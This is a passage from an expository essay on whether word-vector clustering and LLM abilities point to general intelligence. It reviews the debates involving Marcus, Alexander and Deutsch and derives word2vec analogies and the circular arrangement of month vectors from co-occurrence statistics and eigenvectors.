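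They also disagreed about what human evolution shows. Humans do science and chimpanzees don't, which looks like a sudden jump. Ngo replied that the two species have very similar brains and separated too recently for evolution to have produced a fundamentally new way of thinking. He attributed most of the difference to small adaptations and to culture, which lets each generation build on the last. The similarity also fits a nearly opposite account, which Deutsch gave in *Creative Blocks*, a 2012 essay in *Aeon*. He reasoned that the genetic differences between humans and chimpanzees are few, so whatever makes people generally intelligent must fit into them, and researchers may be missing only a single idea.

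A jump in test scores would not settle the matter either. Carl Shulman, another participant in the exchange, pointed out that small reductions in the error rate of each step could have very large effects on long chains of reasoning. If a task takes $n$ steps, and the chance of a mistake at each is $e$, then the chance of getting through without a mistake is

$$P=(1-e)^n$$

provided the mistakes are independent. For a task of 100 steps, an error rate of 5% gives a success rate of about 0.6%. Cutting the error rate to 1% raises success to 37%, and cutting it to 0.1% raises it to 90%. From outside, the machine would seem to have acquired a new ability, although it had only become more careful at something it could already do.

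The evidence for a gap would be stronger if one ability stayed flat while developers added data and computing power and everything else improved, and then appeared only when they added a new kind of component. Yudkowsky believes this has happened before, when transformers learned patterns that earlier networks had failed to learn. Steady improvement on unfamiliar tasks as developers extend one method would be evidence for the continuum. In both cases the sceptic has to name the missing ability beforehand. Otherwise, the sceptic could say of any ability a machine gains that it never required crossing the gap.

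### Athens, Delphi and two trophies

Marcus did name abilities beforehand. His 2020 essay in The Gradient, *GPT-2 and the Nature of Intelligence*, begins by acknowledging the grouping's strengths. When he gave OpenAI's GPT-2 a sentence about growing up in Athens and the words "I speak fluent", the model continued with "Greek". It also matched Rome with Italian and Shanghai with Mandarin. GPT-2 has no list of countries or table of languages, and Marcus wrote that the leap from a place to a language "seems astonishing". He also praised the model's grammar, its ability to stay on topic and its tolerance of typing errors, and noted that engineers had not needed to write rules for any of this.

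He was testing Geoffrey Hinton's hope that "thought vectors" would lead to common sense and reasoning. In 2015 Hinton told the *Guardian* that researchers at Google were working on these vectors, which would represent thoughts as numbers in the way that word2vec represents words. Hinton cited the sum in which Paris minus France plus Italy gives Rome. If Hinton was right, GPT-2 was a good place to look for common sense and reasoning, since it had learned from 40 gigabytes of text with almost nothing built in.

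Marcus found very little reasoning in GPT-2. When he described putting two trophies on a table and adding another, the model gave the total as five. For four plates with one cookie each, it gave the total as "24, 5 as a topping and 2 as the filling". Given that A is bigger than B and B is bigger than C, it output that A is bigger than B, repeating the first premise. Given that everyone in Springfield loves Susan and that Peter lives in Springfield, one continuation said that Peter felt no love for her at all. The model scored about 20.6% on a small benchmark Marcus had introduced a month earlier.

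GPT-2 was also less reliable about the geography of places other than famous cities. It wrote that someone who grew up on the Greek island of Mykonos spoke "fluent Creole". In another test, the prompt stated that Delphi is in Greece and asked what a man from there most likely speaks. Three attempts gave Greek, Latin and Coptic Arabic. GPT-2 produced the name of a language, but often the wrong one. Marcus concluded that networks like GPT-2 generally learn what kind of word belongs in a sentence without reliably representing what the sentence is about.

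Some of these results reflect the test more than the model. Marcus tried five less prominent places and counted only one answer as correct. In three of the four failures, GPT-2 gave fluent Spanish to a person from Cleveland and a person from Trenton, and fluent English to a person from Hamburg. But people seldom mention that they are fluent in the language everyone around them speaks. Someone from Cleveland who mentions being fluent in a language may well mean Spanish, so GPT-2 may have been making a reasonable prediction about what people write. Only the answer for Mykonos was clearly wrong. The trophy result is harder to excuse this way, because hardly anyone would write that two and one make five.

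Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, had said that predicting the next word perfectly would be equivalent to understanding. Marcus answered that prediction is only one part of comprehension. People understand sentences they did not predict, such as a line of poetry that compares a lover to a summer's day. In his view, a reader of the trophy story has to keep track of what is on the table, and predicting that the next word will be a number doesn't accomplish this.

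### Which of the failures lasted

In *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling*, Scott Alexander says that later versions of the models quickly fixed most of the flaws on Marcus's lists. His essay *My Bet*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, uses the 2020 essay as its first example of a cycle. A company releases a model that does amazing things, and a critic finds trivial tasks that it fails and says they require true intelligence. A bigger model then does those tasks, and critics find slightly harder ones.

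Today's chatbots have no trouble with the trophies, the plates of cookies, the man from Delphi or the comparison of A with C. Marcus, Walter Quattrociocchi and Valerio Capraro no longer base their case on such mistakes. In their 2026 essay against the claim that AGI has arrived, they accept that language models have produced correct proofs for some open problems in mathematics. Those proofs require longer and stricter reasoning than anything in the 2020 tests.

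Marcus also complained in 2020 that GPT-2's answers changed wildly between attempts and when he reworded the question, and this complaint has held up better. The 2026 essay still describes current systems as sensitive to the framing of a prompt and inconsistent outside carefully prepared tests. It cites a 2025 study of medical AI by Gu and colleagues, in which models still scored well after the researchers removed information the models should have needed, but became unstable when the questions changed slightly. A model that gets a diagnosis right without the relevant scan is probably using some other clue in the question. Mitchell calls this shortcut learning and says it is why high scores on a test can fail to carry over to the skill the test is named for.

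In a reply quoted in the second essay, Marcus told Alexander that GPT-3 was more likely than GPT-2 to answer any given example correctly, but that he saw no reason to think the underlying problem had gone away. The psychologist Steven Pinker, writing on his website in *Will future deep learning models with more parameters...*, doubted that larger models would avoid such blunders. He wrote that even if they did, it would not show that they were approaching AGI.

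It is fair to count failures while discounting successes, because a student who gets a simple sum wrong has shown a gap in their arithmetic, while a right answer may have been copied. But each success on a question whose answer nobody could have copied makes copying a less likely explanation overall. Someone who holds Pinker's position then has to say what kind of evidence would count. That cannot be settled by listing blunders, because on his view the conclusion would stand even if the blunders all disappeared.

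### The right answer for other reasons

Chen and colleagues inferred general intelligence from what LLMs can do. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus reply that this repeats the mistake of behaviourism, the school of psychology that studied what animals and people do without asking what goes on inside them. They look instead at how models reach their answers.

Their best evidence is a 2025 study by Loru and colleagues that compared how people and LLMs judge the reliability of news sources. The models' final ratings often matched those of the human evaluators, but the reasons behind them differed, which a comparison of ratings alone would not have shown. When the evidence on a politically controversial source was mixed or incomplete, people often lowered their confidence or withheld judgement, and they mentioned missing corroboration or the consequences of being wrong. The models tended to give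 a confident rating even when the material contained explicit statements that the matter was uncertain.

The finding supports the claim that different processes can produce matching answers, but it doesn't show that the models' process is unintelligent. Chen and colleagues had already said that a machine need not think as a human does. The difference matters here because it predicts where the models will go wrong. A rater that ignores uncertainty will do worst on sources about which little is known. So the study reveals a specific weakness in judgement, which developers could in principle correct without making the models' reasoning more human.

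The same essay also uses economic evidence, which is less convincing. It cites the economist Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI automation will raise productivity by no more than 0.66% over ten years, and a report that only a minority of firms see meaningful returns. Marcus and his co-authors find such figures hard to reconcile with general intelligence. But firms can be slow to reorganise their work around new technology, and a forecast of AI's economic effects is at best an indirect measure of what AI systems can do now.

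The computer scientist Adnan Darwiche thinks observers draw the wrong lesson even from deep learning's genuine successes. In *Human-Level Intelligence or Animal-Like Abilities?* (2018), he describes deep learning as fitting functions. Given many pairs of inputs and outputs, training finds a formula that turns one into the other. He contrasts this with building a model of a situation and reasoning about it. He was surprised by how many tasks that seem to need understanding need only a fitted function. He therefore takes such a success to reveal more about the task than about the network. On this view, word2vec's capital-city result shows that the relation between a country and its capital leaves a regular pattern in news articles that simple arithmetic can recover.

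Ngo makes much the same observation about chess, Go and protein folding, which programs mastered with far less generality than people had expected, but he still believes in a continuum. The two positions are compatible up to a point. When function fitting solves one task, the natural conclusion is that the task was easier than it looked. But when one network does hundreds of unrelated tasks, including some its developers never thought of, we have to draw that conclusion about every one of them. Either general intelligence is more than all these tasks together, and Darwiche's followers should be able to say what the rest is, or it was always partly function fitting.

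In *Word Meaning in Minds and Machines* (2021), the psychologists Brenden Lake and Gregory Murphy accept that language models are fairly good at capturing which words people find similar. But they argue that people also use words to describe what they see, choose words based on what they want or believe, act on requests, combine words in new ways, and change their beliefs about the world after reading. On this account, a cluster of vectors for the days of the week captures one aspect of the concept of a day but leaves out most of what people use the concept for.

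New combinations show the limits of fixed word vectors especially clearly. A houseboat is a boat, and a boathouse is a building. The simplest way to combine two word vectors is to add them, but

$$v_{\text{house}}+v_{\text{boat}}=v_{\text{boat}}+v_{\text{house}}$$

so the sum is the same for both, and the difference between them is lost. LLMs escape this problem because they compute a new representation for each word in its context. They also follow instructions, and many now accept pictures as well as text, so they meet several of Lake and Murphy's requirements at least in part. Whether they have anything like the desires and beliefs that lead people to choose their words is far less clear.

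The word "concept" may encourage people to see more in the vectors than is there. Mitchell revives a warning that the computer scientist Drew McDermott gave in 1976, when programmers liked to name parts of their programs UNDERSTAND or GOAL. He advised them to use a label such as G0034 instead, and then see whether they could still convince anyone that G0034 implemented any part of understanding. The same test applies to the claim that networks form concepts. Under a neutral name, the vectors still place Tuesday near Thursday, and a program can still use them to apply what it has learned about one day to the other, but no one could learn from them what a Tuesday is.

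### Explanations and extrapolation

Deutsch would not be satisfied even if a network passed all of these tests using the methods that produced the grouping. In his *Aeon* essay, he argues that AGI must be possible because the laws of physics allow a computer to simulate anything a brain does. He also argues that the field has made no progress towards AGI because researchers have the wrong theory of how knowledge grows, and he does not count advances in AI as such progress.

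The wrong theory is induction, the idea that people get general knowledge by observing many cases and extending the pattern. Deutsch illustrates the problem with calendars. For most of his life, every calendar he saw showed a year beginning with 19. He was not surprised when the years changed to begin with 20, because he knew how the calendar works. For the same reason, he expected that years beginning with 19 would not return for another 17,000 years, which he could not have learned from any pattern in his experience.

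He takes his alternative from the philosopher Karl Popper. People begin with a problem, guess at an explanation and then look for errors in it through argument and experiment. The data help eliminate bad guesses, but the guesses are not derived from the data.

Deutsch also argues that a guess is a better explanation when it is hard to vary, meaning that changing its details would stop it from accounting for the facts. *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) compares two explanations of the seasons. In a Greek myth, winter comes because a goddess grieves for her absent daughter. The story would account for winter just as well if she were angry instead, or if she were a different goddess. Modern astronomy explains the seasons by the tilt of the Earth's axis. The details of that explanation cannot be changed so freely, and it implies that Australia has summer when Europe has winter, whether or not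 anyone has been there to look. Deutsch calls this ability to apply beyond the original cases "reach".

Daniel Elton applied these ideas to deep learning in *Applying Deutsch's concept of good explanations to artificial intelligence and neuroscience* (2020). He starts by contrasting neural networks, which are known to do badly on data unlike their training data, with scientific theories, which sometimes predict things no one has seen. He then distinguishes two ways a model can be easy to vary. Internal variability is how much one can change a model without changing its predictions. External variability is how much one has to change a model for it to predict a new kind of data.

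Elton links the internal kind to what statisticians call the Rashomon set, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. For a family of models $F$, it contains every model whose error is within a small margin $\varepsilon$ of the lowest error that any of them achieves:

$$R(\varepsilon)=\{\,f\in F:\ L(f)\le L_{\min}+\varepsilon\,\}$$

Here $L(f)$ is the error of model $f$, and $L_{\min}$ is the lowest error in the family. When the set is large, many different models account for the data almost equally well. Large networks have enormous Rashomon sets because many different settings of their millions or billions of adjustable numbers can produce nearly the same predictions.

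Some of this freedom is harmless. Rotating all of word2vec's vectors together leaves every prediction unchanged, just as a map stays accurate when turned upside down. External variability is more serious. When Myanmar's government began moving from Yangon to Naypyidaw in 2005, anyone who understood what a capital is could work out that ministries would follow. word2vec would have needed more training, on a great deal of new text in which the new city's name appeared near the right words.

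Elton suggests that the human brain has two learning systems. One works much like deep learning and probably handles most perception and movement. The other is creative and produces explanations that are hard to vary, and he considers reproducing it a key challenge for AGI. His proposal makes it easier than Deutsch's does to count the grouping as progress. If human perception depends on something like deep learning, networks may already have one of the systems a general intelligence would use but lack the other.

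### Whether training is a kind of conjecture

Deutsch assumes that a network only extends patterns from its data, but one can also describe training in Popper's terms, as conjecture and refutation. The vectors start as random numbers, which amount to a very bold first guess. Each guess implies a prediction about the next word. The text refutes that prediction to some degree, and the training procedure adjusts the guess slightly. After billions of rounds, the remaining arrangement has survived a great deal of testing. On this description, the closeness of the vectors for Tuesday and Thursday is a conjecture that the training text has not yet refuted.

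Popper's followers can answer that training resembles evolution more than science, and produces useful knowledge with little reach. Deutsch accepts that biological evolution also creates knowledge, through variation and elimination, without anyone thinking. A bird's wing embodies knowledge about air in this sense, but a bird cannot explain lift or use that knowledge to design a propeller.

This answer gives up the objection that networks rely on induction and replaces it with the objection that they don't create explanations. The new objection is about what trained systems can do, so people can check it. If a user tells a current LLM that a country has moved its capital, the LLM can readily say what will happen to the ministries, the embassies and housing prices, without any change to its internal numbers. That shows some reach, although plenty of text describes earlier moves of this kind.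 The mathematical proofs are a harder case. Marcus and his co-authors, citing the mathematician Terence Tao, describe them as the product of rapid search and recombination among existing techniques. Trying combinations and discarding those that fail is recognisably conjecture and criticism. Deutsch would want to know whether any of the surviving combinations contains a new explanation.

In a 2025 conversation, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, asked the physicist David Deutsch to imagine that a future GPT-8 had worked out quantum gravity, the long-sought theory reconciling gravity with quantum mechanics, and could explain how it had done so and why it had chosen that problem. According to The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story*, Deutsch replied that this would be convincing evidence of general intelligence, because human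 thinking "is primarily about choosing motivations".

Windows Central's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says GPT-8 will be true AGI...* objects that a system could solve this one problem without being good at much else. The objection is right under a definition like that of Hendrycks and colleagues, which adds up scores for ten abilities. Deutsch thinks that someone who can create one genuinely new explanation can in principle create any, so for him a single clear case is enough. But he would say that the imagined oracle, which answers every question but never asks one of its own, lacks the most important part of general intelligence, while Chen and colleagues would count it as generally intelligent.

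The model's story would also need checking. An LLM is trained on many scientists' accounts of their discoveries, so it could write a believable one about itself whether or not it was true. Deutsch's test would require a record of the work as it happened, including the problems the system considered and dropped, and evidence that nobody at OpenAI had chosen quantum gravity for it.

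## How word statistics produce the grouping

The second premise of the argument from grouping to AGI is that researchers cannot fully explain how networks form concepts. For word2vec, they had the core of an explanation by 2014 and have since worked it out in enough detail to predict the shape that some groups of words will take. The explanation starts from counts of which words appear near each other.

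### A table of word pairs

Suppose someone goes through Wikipedia and counts, for every pair of words, how often the two appear within a few words of each other. The raw counts mostly show which words are common, since "the" appears near almost everything. A better measure compares each count with what chance would give. If word $i$ makes up a share $P_i$ of the text and word $j$ a share $P_j$, chance alone would produce the pair at a rate of $P_iP_j$. Pointwise mutual information (PMI) is the logarithm of how far the true rate, $P_{ij}$, departs from this:

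$$\mathrm{PMI}(i,j)=\log\frac{P_{ij}}{P_iP_j}$$

If "Paris" and "France" appear together twenty times as often as they would by chance, their PMI is about 3. Two words have a PMI of 0 if they appear together as often as they would by chance, and a negative PMI if they appear together less often than that.

word2vec never computes this table. Even so, Omer Levy and Yoav Goldberg proved in 2014 that its training goal drives the vectors towards it, a result on which Allen and Hospedales (2019), in *Analogies Explained*, build their own. The reason lies in negative sampling, which sets each true neighbour against $q$ random words. Over the whole text, the pair $i,j$ turns up as a true pair at a rate of $P_{ij}$ and as a random one at a rate of $qP_iP_j$. The best the network can do is to learn the odds between the two. Its score for a pair, the product of the word's vector $v_i$ and the neighbour's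 vector $u_j$, stands for the logarithm of those odds, so the ideal score is

$$v_i\cdot u_j=\log\frac{P_{ij}}{q\,P_iP_j}=\mathrm{PMI}(i,j)-\log q$$

With five random words for each true one, "Paris" and "France" would appear as a true pair four times as often as they would as a random pair. The ideal score is then log 4, or about 1.4, which is their PMI of 3.0 minus log 5.

Mathematicians call this factorising a table, which means finding two smaller tables that give the large one when multiplied together. The word vectors form one of the smaller tables and the neighbour vectors the other. They can only approximate the large table, because a vocabulary of 25,000 words has 625 million pairs, while two vectors of 300 numbers for each word come to only 15 million numbers. Training therefore compresses the table, and words with similar rows end up with similar vectors. For example, "Tuesday"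 and "Thursday" have similar rows because both appear near "morning", "meeting" and "last".

The compression doesn't need a neural network. In 1990, researchers were already compressing tables of word statistics directly to represent documents. Allen and Hospedales show that the relationships behind word analogies exist among the columns of the PMI table before compression.

### Four words and two attributes

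A small invented example shows how such a table turns into vectors. Take the words "Paris", "France", "Rome" and "Italy", and give each two hidden attributes: its nation, French or Italian, and its type, city or country. Two words of the same nation get 4 points towards their PMI, and two of different nations lose 4. Sharing a type adds 1 point, and differing in type subtracts 1. The table is then:

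| | Paris | France | Rome | Italy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Paris** | 5 | 3 | −3 | −5 |
| **France** | 3 | 5 | −5 | −3 |
| **Rome** | −3 | −5 | 5 | 3 |
| **Italy** | −5 | −3 | 3 | 5 |

Real text would never give such tidy values. These sixteen numbers fit exactly into four vectors of two numbers each:

$$\text{Paris}=(2,1)\quad \text{France}=(2,-1)\quad \text{Rome}=(-2,1)\quad \text{Italy}=(-2,-1)$$

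For simplicity, each word here uses the same vector as a word and as a neighbour. Multiplying the vectors for "Paris" and "France" gives 2 × 2 + 1 × (−1) = 3, which matches the table, and the other entries can be checked the same way. The attributes reappear in the vectors, with nation as the first number and type as the second, even though the table lists only how strongly words attract each other.

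The analogy follows from simple arithmetic:

$$\text{Paris}-\text{France}+\text{Italy}=(2,1)-(2,-1)+(-2,-1)=(-2,1)=\text{Rome}$$

Subtracting "France" from "Paris" cancels the nation and leaves (0, 2), which is the step from a country to its capital. Adding (0, 2) to "Italy" gives "Rome".

### When an analogy holds

Nobody hands out attributes to the words in real text, so a theory needs a condition that anyone can check against the counts. For vectors that reproduce the PMI table exactly, Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst (2018), in *Towards Understanding Linear Word Analogies*, proved that the analogy holds when this equation is true for every word $w$ in the vocabulary, and only then:

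$$\frac{P(w\mid\text{Paris})}{P(w\mid\text{France})}=\frac{P(w\mid\text{Rome})}{P(w\mid\text{Italy})}$$

If "mayor" is six times as common near "Paris" as near "France", it must also be six times as common near "Rome" as near "Italy". The designers of GloVe, another program for making word vectors, had conjectured this. The proof starts with the logarithm of the first ratio, which, for a neighbouring word $w$ such as "mayor", is the PMI of $w$ with "Paris" minus its PMI with "France". This equals the neighbour vector of $w$ multiplied by the difference between the vectors for "Paris" and "France". The second ratio gives the same expression for "Rome" and "Italy". If the two differences give the same product with every neighbour vector, and those vectors point in enough directions, the differences must be the same.

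No real text passes this test for every word. "Pope", for example, appears near "Rome" far more often than the equation allows. Allen and Hospedales therefore worked out how large the error in the sum will be. They treat an analogy as a kind of paraphrase, in which "Paris" and "Italy" together have the same neighbours as "Rome" and "France" together. Errors arise because the two pairs may have somewhat different neighbours, or because the words in one pair may depend on each other more than the words in the other do. When they measured these errors for "king" minus "man" plus "woman", the total was smallest for "queen".

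Allen and Hospedales pointed out that the proof by Ethayarajh and his co-authors relied on a figure being a parallelogram whenever its opposite sides are equal, which is false in more than two dimensions. The current version of that proof also requires the four words to lie in one plane. Ethayarajh and his co-authors object that Allen and Hospedales offer no systematic evidence that their account fits real vectors. Allen and Hospedales also assume, without proving it for word2vec, that compressing the table preserves sums, which leaves open what the compression keeps.

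### The patterns that survive compression

The answer involves eigenvectors. An eigenvector of a table like this one is a pattern, with one number for each word, that the table reproduces on a larger or smaller scale. In the invented example, one such pattern is nation: +1 for "Paris" and "France", −1 for "Rome" and "Italy". Multiply each entry in the row for "Paris" by the matching number in the pattern and add the results:

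$$5(1)+3(1)+(-3)(-1)+(-5)(-1)=16$$

The row for "France" also gives 16, and the other two rows give −16. The result is the original pattern multiplied by 16, and this multiplier is the pattern's eigenvalue. It measures how much of the table the pattern accounts for. Type is another such pattern, with +1 for the cities and −1 for the countries, and its eigenvalue is 4. The two remaining patterns have an eigenvalue of 0, so dropping them loses nothing. In a real table, thousands of patterns have nonzero eigenvalues, and the best summary of a given length keeps the patterns with the largest ones.

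Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025), in *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*, showed that programs like word2vec learn these heaviest patterns. They replaced word2vec's training goal with a simpler approximation that they could solve on paper. Training went very similarly, and the vectors did about as well on later tasks. Their solution gives the finished vectors from the text statistics and the training settings alone. It also shows that the model learns patterns one at a time until its vectors have no room for more. With Wikipedia as the training text, they found that each of the leading patterns corresponds to a recognisable topic. A network partway through the invented example might have learned nation but not yet type, so it would put "Paris" with "France" and be unable to tell a capital from a country.

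Such networks don't always learn one pattern at a time. *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) describes a simplified model of next-word prediction in which reweighting the training goal leads the network to learn all the patterns at once.

Two formulas condense the result, in the form given by Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*. The one for the table is

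$$M^{\star}_{ij}=\frac{P_{ij}-P_iP_j}{\tfrac12\left(P_{ij}+P_iP_j\right)}\approx\log\frac{P_{ij}}{P_iP_j}$$

This is the gap between the true rate and the chance rate, divided by the average of the two. It is close to PMI for pairs near chance. For example, a pair that appears 1.5 times as often as chance has a value of 0.40 and a PMI of 0.41. For stronger pairs it levels off and never passes 2, so a pair at twenty times chance has a value of 1.8 and a PMI of 3.0. This limit is useful because vectors fitted directly to the PMI table by least squares do poorly on later tasks.

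The vectors then come from the table's eigenvectors:

$$W_{i\mu}=\Phi_{i\mu}\sqrt{|\Lambda_{\mu\mu}|}$$

$W_{i\mu}$ is the number in position $\mu$ of the vector for word $i$. $\Phi_{i\mu}$ is that word's entry in pattern $\mu$, scaled so that the squares of the pattern's entries add up to 1, and $\Lambda_{\mu\mu}$ is the pattern's eigenvalue. In the four-word example, scaling turns each +1 into ½, so the nation number for "Paris" is ½ × √16 = 2, its type number is ½ × √4 = 1, and its vector is (2, 1). Using $M^{\star}$ instead of PMI would change the vector to about (1.38, 0.29), but the sum would still lead to "Rome".

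The 2026 team made its word vectors this way, by counting the pairs in Wikipedia, filling in the table and calculating its eigenvectors, with no gradual training. The grouping still appeared, so at least for fixed word vectors it cannot depend on anything specific to neural networks.

### Analogies without the pairs

Sentences that mention a capital together with its country are at most a small part of the reason the vectors for capitals line up. Hsiao-Yu Chiang and colleagues showed this in 2020 when they removed from the training text the sentences that paired the words of a relation, such as "king" with "queen" and "man" with "woman", and found that the sums still worked.

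Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues explain why in *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (2025). In their model, each word has a list of yes-or-no attributes, such as royal or not royal, and each attribute raises or lowers the chance of two words appearing together by its own factor, whatever the other attributes are. The logarithm in PMI turns this product of factors into a sum, so the PMI table is a sum of simple tables, one for each attribute, just as the invented table combined 4 points for nation with 1 for type. The leading patterns are then the attributes themselves. The model also explains the equal ratios that Ethayarajh and his co-authors require. Going from a country to its capital changes one attribute, which changes the odds of meeting "mayor" by the same factor for France as for Italy.

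The four-word table shows what happens when the pairs go missing. Reset the entries for Paris–France and Rome–Italy from 3 to 0, as if these words met only by chance. Nation and type are still the two strongest patterns, now with eigenvalues of 13 and 7, and two weaker patterns appear with eigenvalues of 3 and −3. Vectors with room for two patterns keep nation and type:

$$\text{Paris}=(1.80,\,1.32)\qquad\text{France}=(1.80,\,-1.32)$$

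"Rome" and "Italy" have the same numbers, except that 1.80 is negative, so the analogy still holds exactly. Multiplying "Paris" by "France" now gives 1.5. The table no longer shows any association between the two words, but the compressed vectors restore half of it, because both words still tend not to appear with "Rome" and "Italy".

The missing pairs matter even less in a larger vocabulary. Eight attributes give 256 possible words and a table of 65,536 entries, just 256 of which pair words that differ only in one chosen attribute. By a theorem of Hermann Weyl, removing those entries can shift the table's eigenvalues by at most about 16, while the eigenvalues that represent the attributes are on the order of 256. "Paris" keeps its place because of all the other words it appears with, such as "mayor", "airport" and "suburbs".

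Korchinski and colleagues checked this on Wikipedia, using a vocabulary of 10,000 words and the 19,544 questions from the original word2vec test. They reset the table's entries for the word pairs in each kind of analogy, rather than deleting sentences, and accuracy hardly fell. In a version of the model with twelve attributes, they kept 15% of the possible words, which removed more than 97% of the table, and added random noise. The analogies still worked very well. Accuracy dropped only when the vectors became so long that they began to store the noise too.

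The model greatly simplifies language, in which a word such as "bank" has several meanings, each with its own neighbours, and many attributes form hierarchies, such as spaniel, dog, animal. But the missing-pairs result matters to both sides of the argument about AGI. It supports the view that the grouping comes from word statistics, but it also counts against the simplest sceptical account, in which the vectors just store statements that somebody wrote down, because the vectors recover a relation even after the sentences that paired the words are removed.

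### Why the months form a circle

Yes-or-no attributes cannot describe a date or a place. In the vectors of both small and large language models, the twelve months lie roughly on a circle, with December next to January, and historical years lie along a curve. The 2026 paper derives both shapes from the single assumption that how often two months or two years appear together in text depends only on how far apart they are in time.

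For months, that means "March" and "May" appear together about as often as "October" and "December", since both pairs are two months apart. Each row of the table is then the row above it moved along by one place, and December wraps round to January. Mathematicians have long known that the eigenvectors of such a table are waves. The slowest wave rises and falls once in the twelve months, and it comes in two versions, a cosine and a sine. If these are the strongest patterns, then month number $m$, counting from January as 1, gets the numbers

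$$\left(a\cos\frac{2\pi m}{12},\;a\sin\frac{2\pi m}{12}\right)$$

where $a$ is the same for every month. These are the coordinates of twelve evenly spaced points on a circle of radius $a$. Further numbers in the vectors follow faster waves, which go through two or more cycles in a year. They are weaker, but they bend the circle out of its plane, into something like the shape of a crisp.

Years run in a line rather than a cycle, so their waves fit between two ends and produce an open, rippled curve. Karkada and colleagues found that in real text the strength of the link between two months or two years falls roughly exponentially with the time between them. From this they calculated the full curve, including how strong each wave should be relative to the others.

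They compared the prediction with vectors made from 3.37 million Wikipedia articles and with the internal representations of Gemma 2 2B, a small large language model from Google. Both showed the predicted circle and curve, but with some exceptions. The Wikipedia curve has kinks at the two world wars, because so many articles discuss those years that they don't fit the pattern of other years. Gemma processes a year digit by digit, so its representations of 1735, 1835 and 1935 resemble one another because of their shared digits. The theory also tends to mispredict the overall size of the waves, because it assumes that the table has no negative eigenvalues, while the real table has about as many negative as positive ones.

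The same mathematics shows why anyone can recover a date or a position from the vectors with a simple formula. A linear read-out multiplies each number in a vector by a fixed weight and adds the results, and researchers have recovered the latitude and longitude of places from large language models in this way. Position along a line is a straight ramp, and a sum of waves can imitate a ramp: the slow waves give its rough shape and the faster ones correct it. A word's vector contains the heights of these waves at that word's position, so a weighted sum of them gives back the position. The proof, which assumes evenly spaced words, puts a limit on the error. If the read-out uses the $r$ strongest waves and the words lie in $D$ dimensions, the squared error shrinks in proportion to

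$$r^{-1/D}$$

Halving it takes about twice as many waves for years ($D = 1$) and about four times as many for places on a map ($D = 2$).

Karkada and colleagues tested the read-out only on years. They took the vectors for the years 1900 to 2020, fitted the weights on 60 randomly chosen years, and tested those weights on the rest. They repeated this a hundred times. The error on the fitted years fell at about the predicted rate as they included more waves.

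They made a looser comparison for places, using the 48 states of the mainland United States. They calculated the patterns that would arise if two states' co-occurrence depended only on the distance between their centres, then mapped these patterns and those from the Wikipedia vectors, from a Google model that turns whole texts into vectors, and from Gemma. In all of them, the strongest patterns change slowly across the country, much as the theory predicts. But the researchers judged this likeness by eye, and they left out Gemma's strongest pattern because it mainly separated states with two-part names, such as New York, from the rest. The evidence is therefore weaker for states than for months and years.

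Like the analogies, the circle of months still appears without the data on the months' own pairs. Karkada and colleagues reset every entry between two months to the level of chance and calculated vectors of 1,000 numbers from the rest of the table. The months still formed a circle in the right order because of how often they appear near other words. For example, "ski" appears more often near "December" than near "August", while "beach" appears more often near "August". A table with only the months and ten such seasonal words was enough to rebuild the circle, but one with the months and the number words from "one" to "seventeen" was not.

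### What the analogy test measures

The theory is sounder than the test that made word2vec famous. Ethayarajh and his co-authors note that the sum can lead to the right answer without landing exactly on it, because the scoring excludes the words in the question. In the four-word example, if each vector were a single number, "Paris" and "France" might both be 2 and "Rome" and "Italy" both −2. For "France is to Paris as Italy is to what?", the sum "Paris" − "France" + "Italy" would be 2 − 2 − 2 = −2, a tie between "Rome" and "Italy". Excluding "Italy" leaves "Rome", so the program would be marked correct even though its vectors contain no information about which words are capitals.

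*Can language models learn analogical reasoning?* (2023) reports a related criticism from Anna Rogers and colleagues, who found in 2017 that scores tend to depend on how closely related all the words in a question already are. A program that picks a word closely related to "Italy" will often be right whether or not it has captured the relation. The paper adds that these questions differ from the ones psychologists use to test analogical reasoning in people.

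Accuracy also varies enormously from one relation to another. Ethayarajh and his co-authors trained vectors on Wikipedia and scored the original questions by type. These are some of their results, with the number of times a typical pair appeared together in the text:

| Relation | Correct answers | Median count of the pair |
|---|---|---|
| Capitals of well-known countries | 95.4% | 3,436.5 |
| Nationality adjectives | 91.8% | 3,147 |
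| Comparatives (such as "big" and "bigger") | 87.2% | 194.5 |
| American cities and their states | 74.4% | 4,483 |
| Opposites | 55.4% | 49 |
| Currencies | 9.2% | 19 |

Capitals, the example in the famous chart, are the best case. Writers seldom mention a country and its currency in the same passage, so the statistics for currencies are sparse and chance features of the text can distort the vectors. Frequency doesn't fully explain accuracy, because cities and states appear together most often but still do worse than comparatives. The consistency of the pairs in a relation is a better guide. Ethayarajh and colleagues measured this with PMI plus $\log P_{ij}$, which their theory requires to be the same for every pair in a relation. Accuracy tended to be lower in relations where this quantity varied more, with a correlation of −0.70. Words with several meanings also cause problems. "Open is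 to closed as high is to low" makes sense to a person, but each of those words has other uses that alter its counts.

These flaws weaken the test as a measure of reasoning more than they weaken the account of the vectors. The account correctly predicts that the sums will fail for rare pairs and ambiguous words.

### What the counts leave out

A table of word pairs has one row for "May", and that row mixes the month with the verb. In vectors made from the table, "May" therefore sits away from the circle of months, and Karkada and colleagues had to exclude it when they calculated the circle's position. "May" is also out of place in Gemma when the prompt is just that word. When the prompt makes clear that the word names a month, "May" moves towards its place on the circle as the sentence passes through the model's layers. The theory predicts where "May" should end up, but Karkada and colleagues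 say they cannot yet explain how the layers move it there.

The counts also ignore word order. If the window covers the whole sentence, "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" add the same pairs to the table, so no theory built on the table alone can explain how a network tells them apart. Such a theory may still describe what networks learn first. Karkada and colleagues cite several studies in which language models learned simple statistics such as pair counts before more complicated ones, and they suggest that a model builds its handling of context on top of that early arrangement.

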